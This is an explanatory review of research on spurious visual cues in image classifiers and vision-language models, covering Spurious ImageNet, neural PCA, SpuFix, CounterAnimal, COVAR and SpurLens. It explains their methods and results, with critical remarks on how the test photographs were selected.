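A spuriosity ranking can show that a model does worse on otters out of water. But apart from a few mislabelled pictures, every photograph in the ranking contains an otter, so the ranking can't show how the model would classify water alone. Neuhaus and colleagues tested this with photographs that show a cue without the object.

Neuhaus and colleagues' main example is the bird feeder. A feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one is visible in another 15%. They found photographs of feeders without a hummingbird that four networks all classified as "hummingbird". Two of these photographs show bees sitting on the feeder, and the networks still chose "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

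### Class extensions and shared cues

Neuhaus and colleagues describe two ways in which a spurious feature can be harmful, that is, trigger the class on its own. Let C_k be the set of all images that contain an object of class k, and S the set of all images that contain the cue. In a spurious class extension, the classifier predicts k on

C_k ∪ S

A classifier can predict class k on every image with the object, the cue or both, instead of only on images with the object (C_k). It then labels feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Ordinary test accuracy hardly reflects these errors, because few test photographs show the cue without the object. Neuhaus and colleagues warn that people would probably notice them only after deploying the classifier.

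A spurious shared feature appears in images of two classes. For example, water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more of the training photographs with jets show fireboats. The classifier therefore associates jets with "fireboat" and mislabels many fountains as fireboats. These errors do lower test accuracy, because the test set includes fountains.

Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also appear in photographs of bees. A feeder can therefore lead a model to predict "hummingbird" both when the garden is empty and when the correct label is "bee".

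### Neural PCA step by step

Singla and Feizi ranked single units by their class averages, and a feeder that appears in 15% of the photographs adds little to those averages. Neuhaus and colleagues instead examine how the photographs of a class differ from one another. They use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most.

They begin with the products of weight and activation that make up the class score:

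ψ_kj(x) = w_kj φ_j(x)

Units with little influence on class k have values close to zero. The next step is to average the products over all training images labelled k, which gives ψ̄_k, and to compute the covariance matrix

M_k = Σ_(x in class k) (ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k)(ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of this matrix, v_1 to v_2048, are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The photographs of the class vary most along v_1, and each later direction captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Each direction is a neural PCA component and can combine many units.

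The last step finds how much each component contributes to the class score. The position of image x along direction l is ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩. Because the score simply adds up all the entries of ψ_k(x), moving one unit of length along v_l changes the score by the sum of v_l's entries. The contribution is therefore

α_kl(x) = (Σ_j v_lj) · ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩

and the class score is

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl(x) + average score of the class

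Suppose that a network had only two units, with average products of 3.0 and 2.0 for "hummingbird", and that photographs with feeders differ from the rest along v = (0.8, 0.6). The direction v then represents the feeder, which neither unit does by itself. One such photograph has products of 5.0 and 3.5. It differs from the average by (2.0, 1.5), so its position along v is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.5. The entries of v add up to 1.4, so the component adds 1.4 × 2.5 = 3.5 to the score.

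Photographs could vary a great deal along a direction such as (0.7, −0.7) without affecting the score, because the two changes would cancel out. Neural PCA would also miss a cue that was equally strong in every photograph of a class, because such a cue would produce no variation, though it would rank highly by Singla and Feizi's average.

### Choosing and labelling the components

Neuhaus and colleagues also used a robust ResNet-50, though not the same one as Singla and Feizi. They needed a robust network mainly to visualise the components. Starting from a plain grey image g, a program makes the change that raises the component's contribution as far as possible:

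z = g + argmax_(‖δ‖₂ ≤ 30) α_kl(g + δ)

Unlike the photographs used in Singla and Feizi's feature attacks, a grey image contains nothing to amplify, so anything recognisable in the resulting image comes from what the network has learned. For one "hummingbird" component, the resulting image shows a feeder but no bird.

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues generated such images for the 128 components with the greatest variance. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. A machine-learning researcher then looked at each generated image, the five training photographs with the highest contribution from the component, and heatmaps for all six. A component counted as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, all five photographs contained that thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object.

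This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked them and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

### The case against labelling single neurons

Salient ImageNet lists 630 spurious features in 357 classes, almost twice as many features as Neuhaus and colleagues found. They attribute much of the difference to their stricter criteria. They looked only for harmful spurious features and required both labellers to agree, while Singla and Feizi looked for any spurious feature and accepted a majority vote.

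Neuhaus and colleagues' main objection to using single neurons is that the top five neurons of a class often respond to the same photographs, so inspecting all five may reveal little more than inspecting one. To test this, they calculated neural PCA components for Singla and Feizi's own robust network. They compared the top five components with the top five neurons in all 1,000 classes, using the five training photographs that most activated each component or neuron.

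The neurons produced the most duplicates for "badger", "king snake" and "groom", with 24 to 28 pairs of identical photographs per class. Three of the badger neurons had the same five photographs. Neural PCA produced at most 10 identical pairs for a class, which was "lumbermill". The two methods were similar for "barbershop", with 8 identical pairs for the PCA components and 6 for the neurons.

Four of the "groom" neurons respond to very similar pictures, yet the crowd workers labelled three of them spurious and one core. Three of the four decisions were by three votes to two. The PCA components for the same class separate the bride, the ceiling and lamps, and the trees and bushes. For "king snake", one component responds to the hands holding the snake, a cue that none of the top five neurons picked out.

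Neuhaus and colleagues also report that Salient ImageNet has no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in their test, including "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala". The cues for these three classes also mislead Singla and Feizi's robust ResNet-50, so the choice of network does not explain the omissions. The count of 46 may be slightly too high, since it includes "bullet train", and Singla and Feizi did label the top-ranked feature of that class spurious.

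The comparison is also one-sided, because all 100 classes come from the 233 in which neural PCA had found a spurious feature. In the other direction, at least 169 of Salient ImageNet's 357 classes have no feature on the new list. Some of those classes' features may be real cues that are too weak to trigger the class on their own, and others may be labelling mistakes. For a sensitivity test, it is best to treat the lists as two incomplete samples of ImageNet's cues.

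### The photographs and the score

The test set, Spurious ImageNet, covers 100 of the 322 features, each from a different class. Neuhaus and colleagues searched OpenImages, a public collection of about 9 million photographs, and sorted the candidates for each feature by α_kl(x). They accepted a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the cue but not the object, and if at least two of four chosen networks predicted the feature's class. They collected 75 photographs for each feature, 7,500 in total.

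A model that does not depend on the cue should give the class a much lower probability for these photographs than for real members of the class. The score for a class is the area under the curve (AUC), which can be read as a comparison of pairs:

AUC_k = share of pairs (x, x′) with p_k(x) > p_k(x′)

Here x is one of the 50 ImageNet validation images of class k, x′ is one of the 75 photographs without the object, and p_k is the model's probability for the class. A score of 1 means that p_k is higher for every validation image than for any cue-only photograph, and 0.5 means that p_k separates the two groups no better than chance. The overall score, mAUC, is the average over the 100 classes.

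AUC compares probabilities, not final answers, so a model can have a high AUC and still misclassify many images. If a model gave "hummingbird" a probability of 0.95 for every real hummingbird and 0.80 for every bare feeder, its AUC would be a perfect 1, but it would classify every feeder as a hummingbird. One ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", where the cue is handwritten text, but still classifies more than 70% of the photographs without a quill as "quill". For "puck", its AUC is 0.69, and it classifies every photograph without a puck as "puck".

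A low score can result from a model's trouble recognising real members of a class rather than from a strong cue. If the model gives them low probabilities, cue-only photographs will more often rank above them. More accurate models tend to have a higher mAUC, and some of this advantage could come from recognising the real objects better.

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the errors behind such scores. It used the same photographs to test whether a system with a ResNet-50 can recognise that an image belongs to none of the 100 classes. Using only the network's highest class probability gave an AUC of 83.1%. The paper's method, which compares an image's features with the average features of subgroups within each class, reached 85.3%, the best of 12 methods. But when the threshold was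 set to accept 95% of real class images, the paper's method also accepted 58% of the cue-only photographs, and the simple method accepted 74%. These AUCs are not directly comparable with mAUC, because they pool all the classes instead of testing one at a time.

### What pretraining changes

Neuhaus and colleagues compared networks trained only on the usual 1,000 classes (ImageNet-1k) with networks that first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Most of the latter then had further training, or fine-tuning, on the 1,000 classes. These are some of the mAUC scores:

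| Network | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned | ImageNet-21k without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.939 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 0.845 | 0.905 | – |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| DeiT3-S | 0.851 | 0.845 | – |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helps in nearly every case. One plausible reason is that some of the cues, including bird feeder, flag and eucalyptus, are separate classes in that dataset. A network trained to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds can't rely on the feeder to identify the bird.

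The last column partly reflects the larger number of classes. For a picture of a feeder, a network with 21,000 classes can output "bird feeder", while one with 1,000 classes has to output something else. The fine-tuned networks no longer have the extra classes, yet ConvNeXt-L keeps about three-quarters of its improvement, so pretraining seems to have also changed what the network learned.

Fine-tuning usually removes part of the benefit. Neuhaus and colleagues say this also holds for the Swin transformers, but their figures show the opposite. Swin-B rises from 0.808 to 0.877 with fine-tuning, and Swin-L from 0.820 to 0.898.

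Pretraining on captions gives similar results to pretraining on more classes. A CLIP ViT-L/14 pretrained on two billion image-text pairs and fine-tuned on ImageNet scores 0.912, and a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k scores 0.914. Because this CLIP model was fine-tuned to predict ImageNet's labels, its score is weak evidence about zero-shot CLIP, which ranked last in relative core sensitivity on Salient ImageNet-1M.

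Training on more images does not guarantee a higher score. A ResNet-50 with semi-supervised training on a billion Instagram images scores 0.850, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1k (0.851). A ResNet-101 also trained only on ImageNet-1k scores just 0.748, although it is more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that harmful features are mainly a problem of the training set, but the gap of 0.1 between these two similar networks suggests that training details matter too. Image resolution also has some effect. A CLIP ConvNeXt-L scores 0.858 with images 224 pixels wide and 0.879 with images 384 pixels wide.

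Even the best models do poorly on some classes. Some fine-tuned models still have an AUC of only about 0.5 in their worst classes, and "bakery", "flagpole", "wing" and "pole" remain difficult. Flags and flagpoles are separate classes in ImageNet-21k, but even networks trained on both and never fine-tuned have trouble distinguishing them.

### How the photographs were selected

The robust ResNet-50, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B helped to choose the photographs. A photograph entered the test only if at least two of these four networks made the error on it. The four therefore make at least 15,000 errors in their combined 30,000 predictions, regardless of how often they make such errors in general. The selection doesn't guarantee a minimum number of errors for any other model, although it probably also raises the error counts of close relatives of the four to some extent.

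All four are convolutional, so a cue that misleads only transformers could not have entered the test. This gives transformers an advantage, but their scores are not clearly better. Among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, ViT-B scores about the same as ResNet-50 and EfficientNetV2-L. VOLO-D5, a transformer, has the highest score in this group (0.882), but it is also the most accurate. Neuhaus and colleagues see no clear trend by architecture, and correcting for the selection would, if anything, make transformers look worse.

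The selection may also exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. ConvNeXt-L is closely related to ConvNeXt-B, and the two have almost identical scores without pretraining. They gain 0.107 and 0.090 from pretraining, more than the other networks in the table. ViT-B has no close relative among the four and gains 0.067, which may be a better guide to the real effect. However, EfficientNetV2-L gains only 0.042 despite its relation to EfficientNet-B5, so the selection does not explain all the differences.

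The cues also misled a network in a small check without this filter. Neuhaus and colleagues gathered ten photographs each of bird feeders, of canals and buildings without gondolas, and of US flags without flagpoles, without using a network to choose them. The robust ResNet-50 classified 21 of the 30 as "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole". The check covers only one network and three of the strongest cues, so it can't replace an unfiltered version of the whole test.

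Generated images can also be used to test the cues. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) describes an image generator trained to produce a class's spurious feature. In five of six classes (all but "flagpole"), 75 generated images misled a group of four classifiers more often than the photographs in Spurious ImageNet did. One of the four was a ViT-B/16, so the cues also affect a transformer. The images were not picked by hand, but training rewarded the generator for producing spurious features, so its images may show them in an unusually pure form.

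### SpuFix

The breakdown of the class score also suggests a simple remedy. If S_k is the set of spurious components for class k, SpuFix subtracts their positive contributions:

f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ_(l ∈ S_k) max(α_kl(x), 0)

In the two-unit example, SpuFix would remove the feeder's contribution of 3.5 from the "hummingbird" score without retraining or new labels. It removes only the part of the cue that exceeds the class average, because α_kl measures differences from that average.

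The robust ResNet-50's mAUC rises from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy falls from 57.4% to 56.8%. The AUC for "bookshop" changes the most, from 0.332 to 0.932. Before the fix, the model was more likely to take a photograph of another shop's front for a bookshop than a photograph of a real one. Some of the lost accuracy comes from test photographs in which the object is cropped out, as often happens with balance beams and pucks.

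SpuFix and the photographs depend on the same α values, which could favour SpuFix in this test. But SpuFix also reduced the errors from 21 to 7 on the 30 photographs chosen without using any network.

To apply SpuFix to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in that network's weighted features that varies most closely with α_kl across the training images of the class. The gains on these other networks are much smaller. ConvNeXt-L without pretraining improves from 0.803 to 0.819, and the CLIP ViT-L/14 from 0.912 to 0.914. Either the matched directions only partly capture the cues, or these networks also rely on cues that were not found using the robust network.

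### Newer models and methods

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) finds spurious cues among the transformer's own features. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are easier to interpret than single units, so a robust network is no longer needed. For each of seven ImageNet classes, the researchers traced which features led to the prediction for one photograph and identified the spurious one. For "freight car", the spurious feature was graffiti, which combined with features for containers and wheels.

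Switching off the spurious feature raised mAUC from 0.854 to 0.904 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. SpuFix, which uses all of a class's training images, reached an mAUC of 0.917. These averages probably cover just the seven classes, because SpuFix raised the scores of similar transformers by only about 0.01 on the full test. A single photograph can therefore be enough to find a cue that matters for a whole class, at least when people already know that the class has one.

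Graffiti still affects classifiers built on much newer features. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, trained a linear layer on DINOv3, a recent self-supervised transformer, to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. They changed one learned feature of an image at a time, used a generator to turn the result back into a picture, and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. The features that could change the answer included graffiti and a central view down a receding railway track, a cue that Neuhaus and colleagues had not reported.

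The linear layer was trained on ImageNet photographs, which may explain why an old ImageNet cue reappears. But the cue had a limited effect on accuracy. The classifier already averaged 96.4% across the combinations of car type and track view, and training it to ignore the tracks raised this to 97.2%. The test also had only two classes, so it does not show how DINOv3 would score on Spurious ImageNet.

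Three of the Spurious ImageNet researchers, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, extended the idea in *DASH* (2025) to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They asked 18 models whether each of 2,682 images contained a particular object. Half of the images do, and the other half are photographs that had led models to report the object wrongly. GPT-4o-mini did best overall, answering 86.3% of the questions correctly, but it was right on only 77.0% of the images without the object. InternVL2.5-78B recognised the object in 97.8% of the images that contained it, but also reported it in about half of those that didn't.

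These results have the same selection problem as Spurious ImageNet. Augustin and colleagues used PaliGemma-3B and two LLaVA-NeXT models to search for misleading images. PaliGemma-3B was right on 26.4% of the images without the object, compared with 40.9% for its successor of the same size, PaliGemma2-3B. Some of that difference may be real progress, but the images were chosen partly for the older model's mistakes.

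## COVAR, SpurLens and SpuriVerse: tests for image-text models

The labels behind Salient ImageNet, Hard ImageNet, the spuriosity rankings and Spurious ImageNet all describe features that networks learned from ImageNet. Researchers can use them to show that a model trained on web images and captions relies on some of the same cues, but not to rule out that it relies on others. Three projects from 2025 therefore looked for cues without using these labels.

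### What the ImageNet labels can miss

CLIP also relies on some of the labelled cues. When Singla and colleagues added noise to a background feature of the loggerhead, a sea turtle, CLIP's ViT-B/32 lost 54 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 74 for ResNet-50 and 31 for the supervised ViT-B/32. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues compared the spurious gaps of each pair of models for the same classes, and found an average correlation of 0.69 across the 89 models in the spuriosity study.

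Both results concern cues that people had already found with an ImageNet network. Suppose CLIP had learned from web photographs to associate foxes with snow, while ImageNet's foxes rarely stood in snow. Snow would then have no label, so neither test would detect the association.

CLIP can also fail in ways that an ordinary classifier can't. *From What to How* (2025) reports more than 220 failure cases, which researchers found by hand-inspecting learned CLIP features that contributed more than expected to confident predictions of an ImageNet class. Some came from ambiguous words in the text prompt, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Others came from writing in the picture or from ordinary visual cues.

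CLIP was better than linear classifiers at telling real members of a class from images with only a spurious visual cue, but much worse when words were ambiguous or the image contained misleading text. The visual cues included 50 from Spurious ImageNet, so part of this comparison still favours a model not trained on ImageNet.

### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test around CLIP's weaknesses instead. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They measured the zero-shot accuracy of one CLIP ViT-B/32 on each background. If accuracy for a species varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, they put its photographs on the background with the highest accuracy in an "easy" group and those on the background with the lowest accuracy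 in a "hard" group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 species and about 13,100 photographs. The model used to define the easy and hard groups was 30.2 points less accurate on the hard photographs. Accuracy fell by 9.4 to 24.2 points for 20 other CLIP models and by 7.7 to 20.3 points for 15 networks trained on ImageNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust to these cues than CLIP models.

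The difference is modest when the two kinds of model are about equally accurate on the easy photographs. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and an ImageNet ViT-B/16 both recognise about 85% of the easy photographs, and they recognise 70.3% and 75.0% of the hard ones, respectively. For a stronger pair, each with about 89% on the easy photographs, the difference is under 2 points. The selection also puts CLIP models at a disadvantage, because a CLIP model was used to choose the hard backgrounds. In Spurious ImageNet, the selection put ImageNet models at a disadvantage instead.

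Wang, Lin and colleagues proved that a simplified linear version of CLIP can learn to rely on the background even when captions name the object. If a background nearly always appears with an object and is the clearer signal of the two, training the model to match images to captions also ties the caption to the background. In a follow-up experiment, 80% of the training images in each of nine classes had the same background colour. CLIP models fine-tuned with captions were no more robust than models fine-tuned with ordinary labels, even when the captions named the colour.

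### Measuring which regions matter to CLIP

A drop in accuracy from one group of photographs to another does not show what caused it. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, therefore developed Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), which measures how much each region of an image contributes to CLIP's answer. CCI needs no additional training.

CLIP's ViT-B/16 cuts an image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and computes a vector for each. Another vector, z, gathers information from the patches, and CLIP compares z with the text vector t. CCI first sorts the patch vectors into seven clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar vectors. In a picture of a swan, one cluster might cover the bird and another the water. Results were similar with three to ten clusters.

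The next step hides one cluster at a time. A transformer decides how much vector i takes from patch j by means of an attention score A(i, j). To hide cluster C_k, CCI changes the scores to

Â_k(i, j) = −∞ if patch j is in C_k, and A(i, j) otherwise

A score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero, so z receives nothing directly from the hidden patches. The pixels stay unchanged, which avoids the unfamiliar grey regions of earlier tests.

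CCI then compares the image's similarity to the text before and after hiding the cluster:

s = cos(z, t)

Δs_k = s − s_k

w_k = Δs_k / Σ_j Δs_j

Here s_k is the similarity with cluster k hidden, and w_k is the importance of that cluster. Suppose the similarity to "swan" is 0.30. It falls to 0.24 with the bird hidden and to 0.28 with the water hidden, and hiding the other clusters changes nothing. The bird then has an importance of 0.75 and the water 0.25. Hiding a distracting region can raise the similarity, which gives that region a negative importance.

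The paper describes hiding the cluster in every layer, but the supplement to the 2026 conference version of *Concept Regions Matter* describes hiding it only in the last transformer block. This difference affects what the scores mean, because by the last block the patches on the swan already contain information from the water, so hiding the water there removes only some of its influence.

To check the scores, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the most important pixels with noise, a few at a time. Accuracy fell faster than with any earlier method they tried. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.181, compared with 0.246 for the best alternative.

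The unit of analysis here is an image region. A region can show which part of an image CLIP uses as evidence, even if nobody anticipated the cue, and it is derived from the model under test rather than from an ImageNet network. But the region is unlabelled, and it does not show whether CLIP responded to the water's colour, texture or reflections.

### Whether CounterAnimal's errors come from backgrounds

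Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to sort CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal. For each misclassified photograph, they computed a heatmap for the class CLIP had predicted. They separated the foreground from the background with GroundedSAM, a program that outlines objects named in a text prompt, and classed each error as foreground-driven or background-driven according to which region the heatmap overlapped. For the foreground-driven errors, they then used GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, to judge whether the predicted and correct classes look alike.

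CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. These errors affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference between the groups. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

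The groups also differ in more than background. Flamingos in the easy group stand in water, while those in the hard group appear against the sky, often in a different pose. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise argues that background cues alone can't explain CounterAnimal's gaps. A correct answer can also rely on the background. In one easy photograph, CLIP correctly named a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, mainly because of the water.

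However, CCI would miss errors caused by the absence of a background cue, which the hard photographs are supposed to test. A heatmap can't highlight a cue that isn't in the photograph. Suppose snow raises CLIP's score for "ice bear". CLIP may then label a polar bear on grass "brown bear", and the heatmap for "brown bear" will fall on the animal. CCI counts this as a foreground error, although CLIP would have been right if there had been snow.

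The instructions for GroundedSAM also specified "foreground objects" in general, so a bucket next to an animal counted as foreground, although it would be spurious by Singla and Feizi's definition. The small share of background errors is good evidence that scenery rarely leads CLIP to a wrong class in these photographs, but much weaker evidence that CLIP's correct predictions would stay correct without the scenery.

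### How COVAR changes one thing at a time

Agarwal and colleagues built their dataset, COVAR, by changing the surroundings of the same object, whereas CounterAnimal compares different animals on different backgrounds. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including zebras and dishwashers. They then used an image editor, Emu2, to place each object in 20 settings that GPT-4o had proposed, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track. This produced 33,000 images. In a study, 41 people rated how well the edited images preserved the object, giving an average of 4.86 out of 5.

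Each of these images also has 11 altered versions, bringing the total to 396,000. Four of the versions shrink the object by extending the scene around it, and two show it from another angle. The remaining five flip the image horizontally or vertically, shift it, crop it or rotate it.

CLIP's ViT-B/16 was 23.8 points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Its accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees and warplanes but fell by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels. Background-driven errors made up 15.6% of all errors, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal.

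The background may not account for all of the 23.8 points. Editing can leave artefacts, and some combinations, such as a dishwasher in a desert, are very strange. A useful control would be to have Emu2 redraw each object's usual background. COVAR already contains a few such cases, including the polar bear in snow, so one could compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar settings within the edited images.

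Shrinking the object had the largest effect on background errors. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and background errors rose from about 7% of all images to about 25%. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track when it was large, but called it a freight car when it was small.

This agrees with what Fatima and colleagues found for ImageNet networks, but CCI probably exaggerates the effect. With seven clusters averaging 28 patches each, a very small object may share a cluster with the surrounding scenery. The heatmap will then overlap mostly with the background even if CLIP's answer depends on the object.

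### How 18 CLIP variants compare

The 18 models differ in size, patch width, image resolution and training data. LAION-2B is a loosely filtered collection of images and captions from the web, while the creators of DataComp-1B and DFN-5B filtered theirs more strictly. SigLIP2 is a more recent relative of CLIP. In the table, all figures are percentages:

| Model (training data) | Accuracy, average of eight image sets | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background share of errors | Background errors among all images | The same, small objects |
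|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14, 378 pixels (DFN-5B) | 56.8 | 65.2 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 18.5 |
| SigLIP2 SO/14 (WebLI) | 54.3 | 63.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 26.7 |
| ViT-bigG/14 (LAION-2B) | 52.5 | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 | 21.7 |
| ViT-L/14 (DataComp-1B) | 51.6 | 62.2 | 15.7 | 5.9 | 20.4 |
| ViT-B/16 (DataComp-1B) | 44.7 | 55.7 | 14.2 | 6.3 | 22.2 |
| ViT-B/32 (DataComp-1B) | 44.5 | 55.8 | 23.6 | 10.4 | 38.4 |
| SigLIP2 B/32 (WebLI) | 43.2 | 54.8 | 36.0 | 16.3 | 34.0 |
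| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 42.5 | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 36.4 | 47.9 | 14.0 | 7.3 | 29.8 |

The last two columns are recalculated by multiplying each model's error rate by the background's share of its errors. They are easier to compare than the shares. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has the lowest background share on new backgrounds, but only because it makes so many other errors.

By this measure, 15 of the 18 models make background errors on 5.5 to 7.5% of all images when tested on new backgrounds. The three outside this range are SigLIP2 SO/14 and the 32-pixel-patch models from SigLIP2 and DataComp-1B. The ViT-H trained on DFN-5B has the highest accuracy and the fewest background errors.

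Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce background reliance. Most of the comparisons support this, but OpenAI's two ViT-B models make about the same number of background errors on new backgrounds, and the one with larger patches does worse only with small objects. The evidence that curated training data helps is weaker, since the background share ranges only from 15.7% to 17.1% among the four ViT-L/14 models with the same resolution.

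Model size seems to make little difference to how often models make background errors. The three LAION-2B models, from ViT-L to the much larger ViT-bigG, make them on 6.5 to 6.8% of the images. But on CounterAnimal, the accuracy drop shrank from 16.0 to 10.6 points across the same three models. Larger models are better at recognising animals in difficult photographs, which would reduce the drop whether or not they rely less on scenery.

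A larger comparison also found little benefit from size. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 image-text models on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object can mislead. They recorded each model's accuracy in the worst of the eight combinations. This accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the number of parameters and 0.41 with the amount of training data. The correlation between the number of parameters and ImageNet accuracy was 0.68.

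When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger model was better in 12 cases and worse in 13. Increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered the score by 6.8 points. One weakness of their measure is that a model that predicts "urban car" too readily will score badly on some combination even if it ignores the background. The wording of the text prompts can therefore affect the result.

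### SpurLens: ranking photographs by named objects

Multimodal language models answer questions about images in words, so they have no fixed list of classes. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues developed *SpurLens* to find these models' spurious cues without human labels. They first published it in *Seeing What's Not There* in 2025 and later added Qwen3.5, a 2026 model.

For each target object, GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear with it. Further questions to GPT-4 remove parts of the object, such as the screen of a laptop, and things that are hard to detect, such as sunlight. An object detector, OWLv2, then searches the photographs for each remaining suggestion. The score of image I for cue f is the detector's highest confidence:

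S(f, I) = max({0} ∪ {c : the detector finds f in I with confidence c})

Sorting images by this score gives a ranking like the spuriosity ranking, but based on one named object instead of a class's labelled neural features. SpurLens takes the K images at each end of the ranking, where K is 50 for ImageNet and 100 for COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined 80 kinds of everyday object. It then asks the model whether the target is present, using three wordings of a yes-or-no question.

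SpurLens computes two gaps, each the difference in the share of "yes" answers between photographs with and without the cue. The perception gap is the spurious gap for photographs that contain the target, where the share of "yes" answers is the accuracy. The hallucination gap is for photographs that do not contain the target. SpurLens computes a gap for every suggested cue and reports the largest one for each object. For a fire hydrant, for example, the cue might be a road. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse.

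SpurLens defines each cue as a named object, so its results are easy to understand and the same cue can be tested on any model. But it can find only cues that GPT-4 generates and OWLv2 can detect. A gap shows that a model's answers change when the object, or something that accompanies it, is present. It doesn't show that the model has learned a feature for that object.

### Objects missed and objects reported when absent

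The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers with and without the strongest cue. A "yes" is correct if the photograph contains the target and a hallucination if it doesn't. The target-free ImageNet photographs cover the 100 classes from Spurious ImageNet.

| Model | Present, Hard ImageNet | Present, COCO | Absent, ImageNet | Absent, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.3 / 93.4 | 95.3 / 80.1 | 12.1 / 0.5 | 13.5 / 1.8 |
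| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.0 / 88.2 | 96.9 / 86.4 | 18.8 / 1.9 | 6.8 / 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 93.1 / 78.1 | 95.0 / 80.0 | 9.0 / 0.5 | 18.1 / 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 96.0 / 82.8 | 95.6 / 79.6 | 18.4 / 1.0 | 21.8 / 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 / 82.4 | 88.0 / 67.6 | 5.2 / 0.2 | 11.2 / 1.4 |

All five models missed more objects when the cue was absent. When it was present, they reported absent objects about 10 to 26 times as often on ImageNet and 5 to 23 times as often on COCO. LLaVA's strongest cue for "bird" was a feeder, the same kind of cue that led ImageNet classifiers to predict hummingbirds.

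Reporting the largest of many gaps inflates the figures. Suppose a model recognises 96% of a class's images and no cue has any effect. The gap between two groups of 50 images would still have a standard error of about 4 points, and the largest of 20 independent gaps would average about 7 points. That is more than Qwen2-VL's gap of 5.9 points on Hard ImageNet. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found evidence of real effects, but the sizes of the smaller gaps are uncertain. The hallucination gaps are less affected by this, because chance variation is small when almost all answers are "no".

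Hallucination rates on ImageNet can be too high because each photograph has only one class label. An image outside the class "seat belt" may still show a seat belt, especially if it shows a car, and a correct "yes" would then count as a hallucination. COCO is more reliable because people have annotated all its categories. The researchers left out three categories, including keyboards, that annotators had often overlooked.

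The cue can differ between models, and Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the results to compare models directly. Still, there is no sign of consistent improvement from Qwen2-VL to Qwen3.5, which has smaller gaps on COCO but larger ones on ImageNet.

Hosseini and colleagues also removed the object's patches before three of the models processed the image. On Hard ImageNet photographs, the models still answered "yes" 31.5 to 50.2% of the time with strong cues and 20.4 to 37.2% of the time without them. Unlike the ImageNet classifiers in the ablation test, these models could answer "no", so a forced choice can't explain the errors. But the missing patches leave an object-shaped gap, and images with such gaps are unfamiliar to the models.

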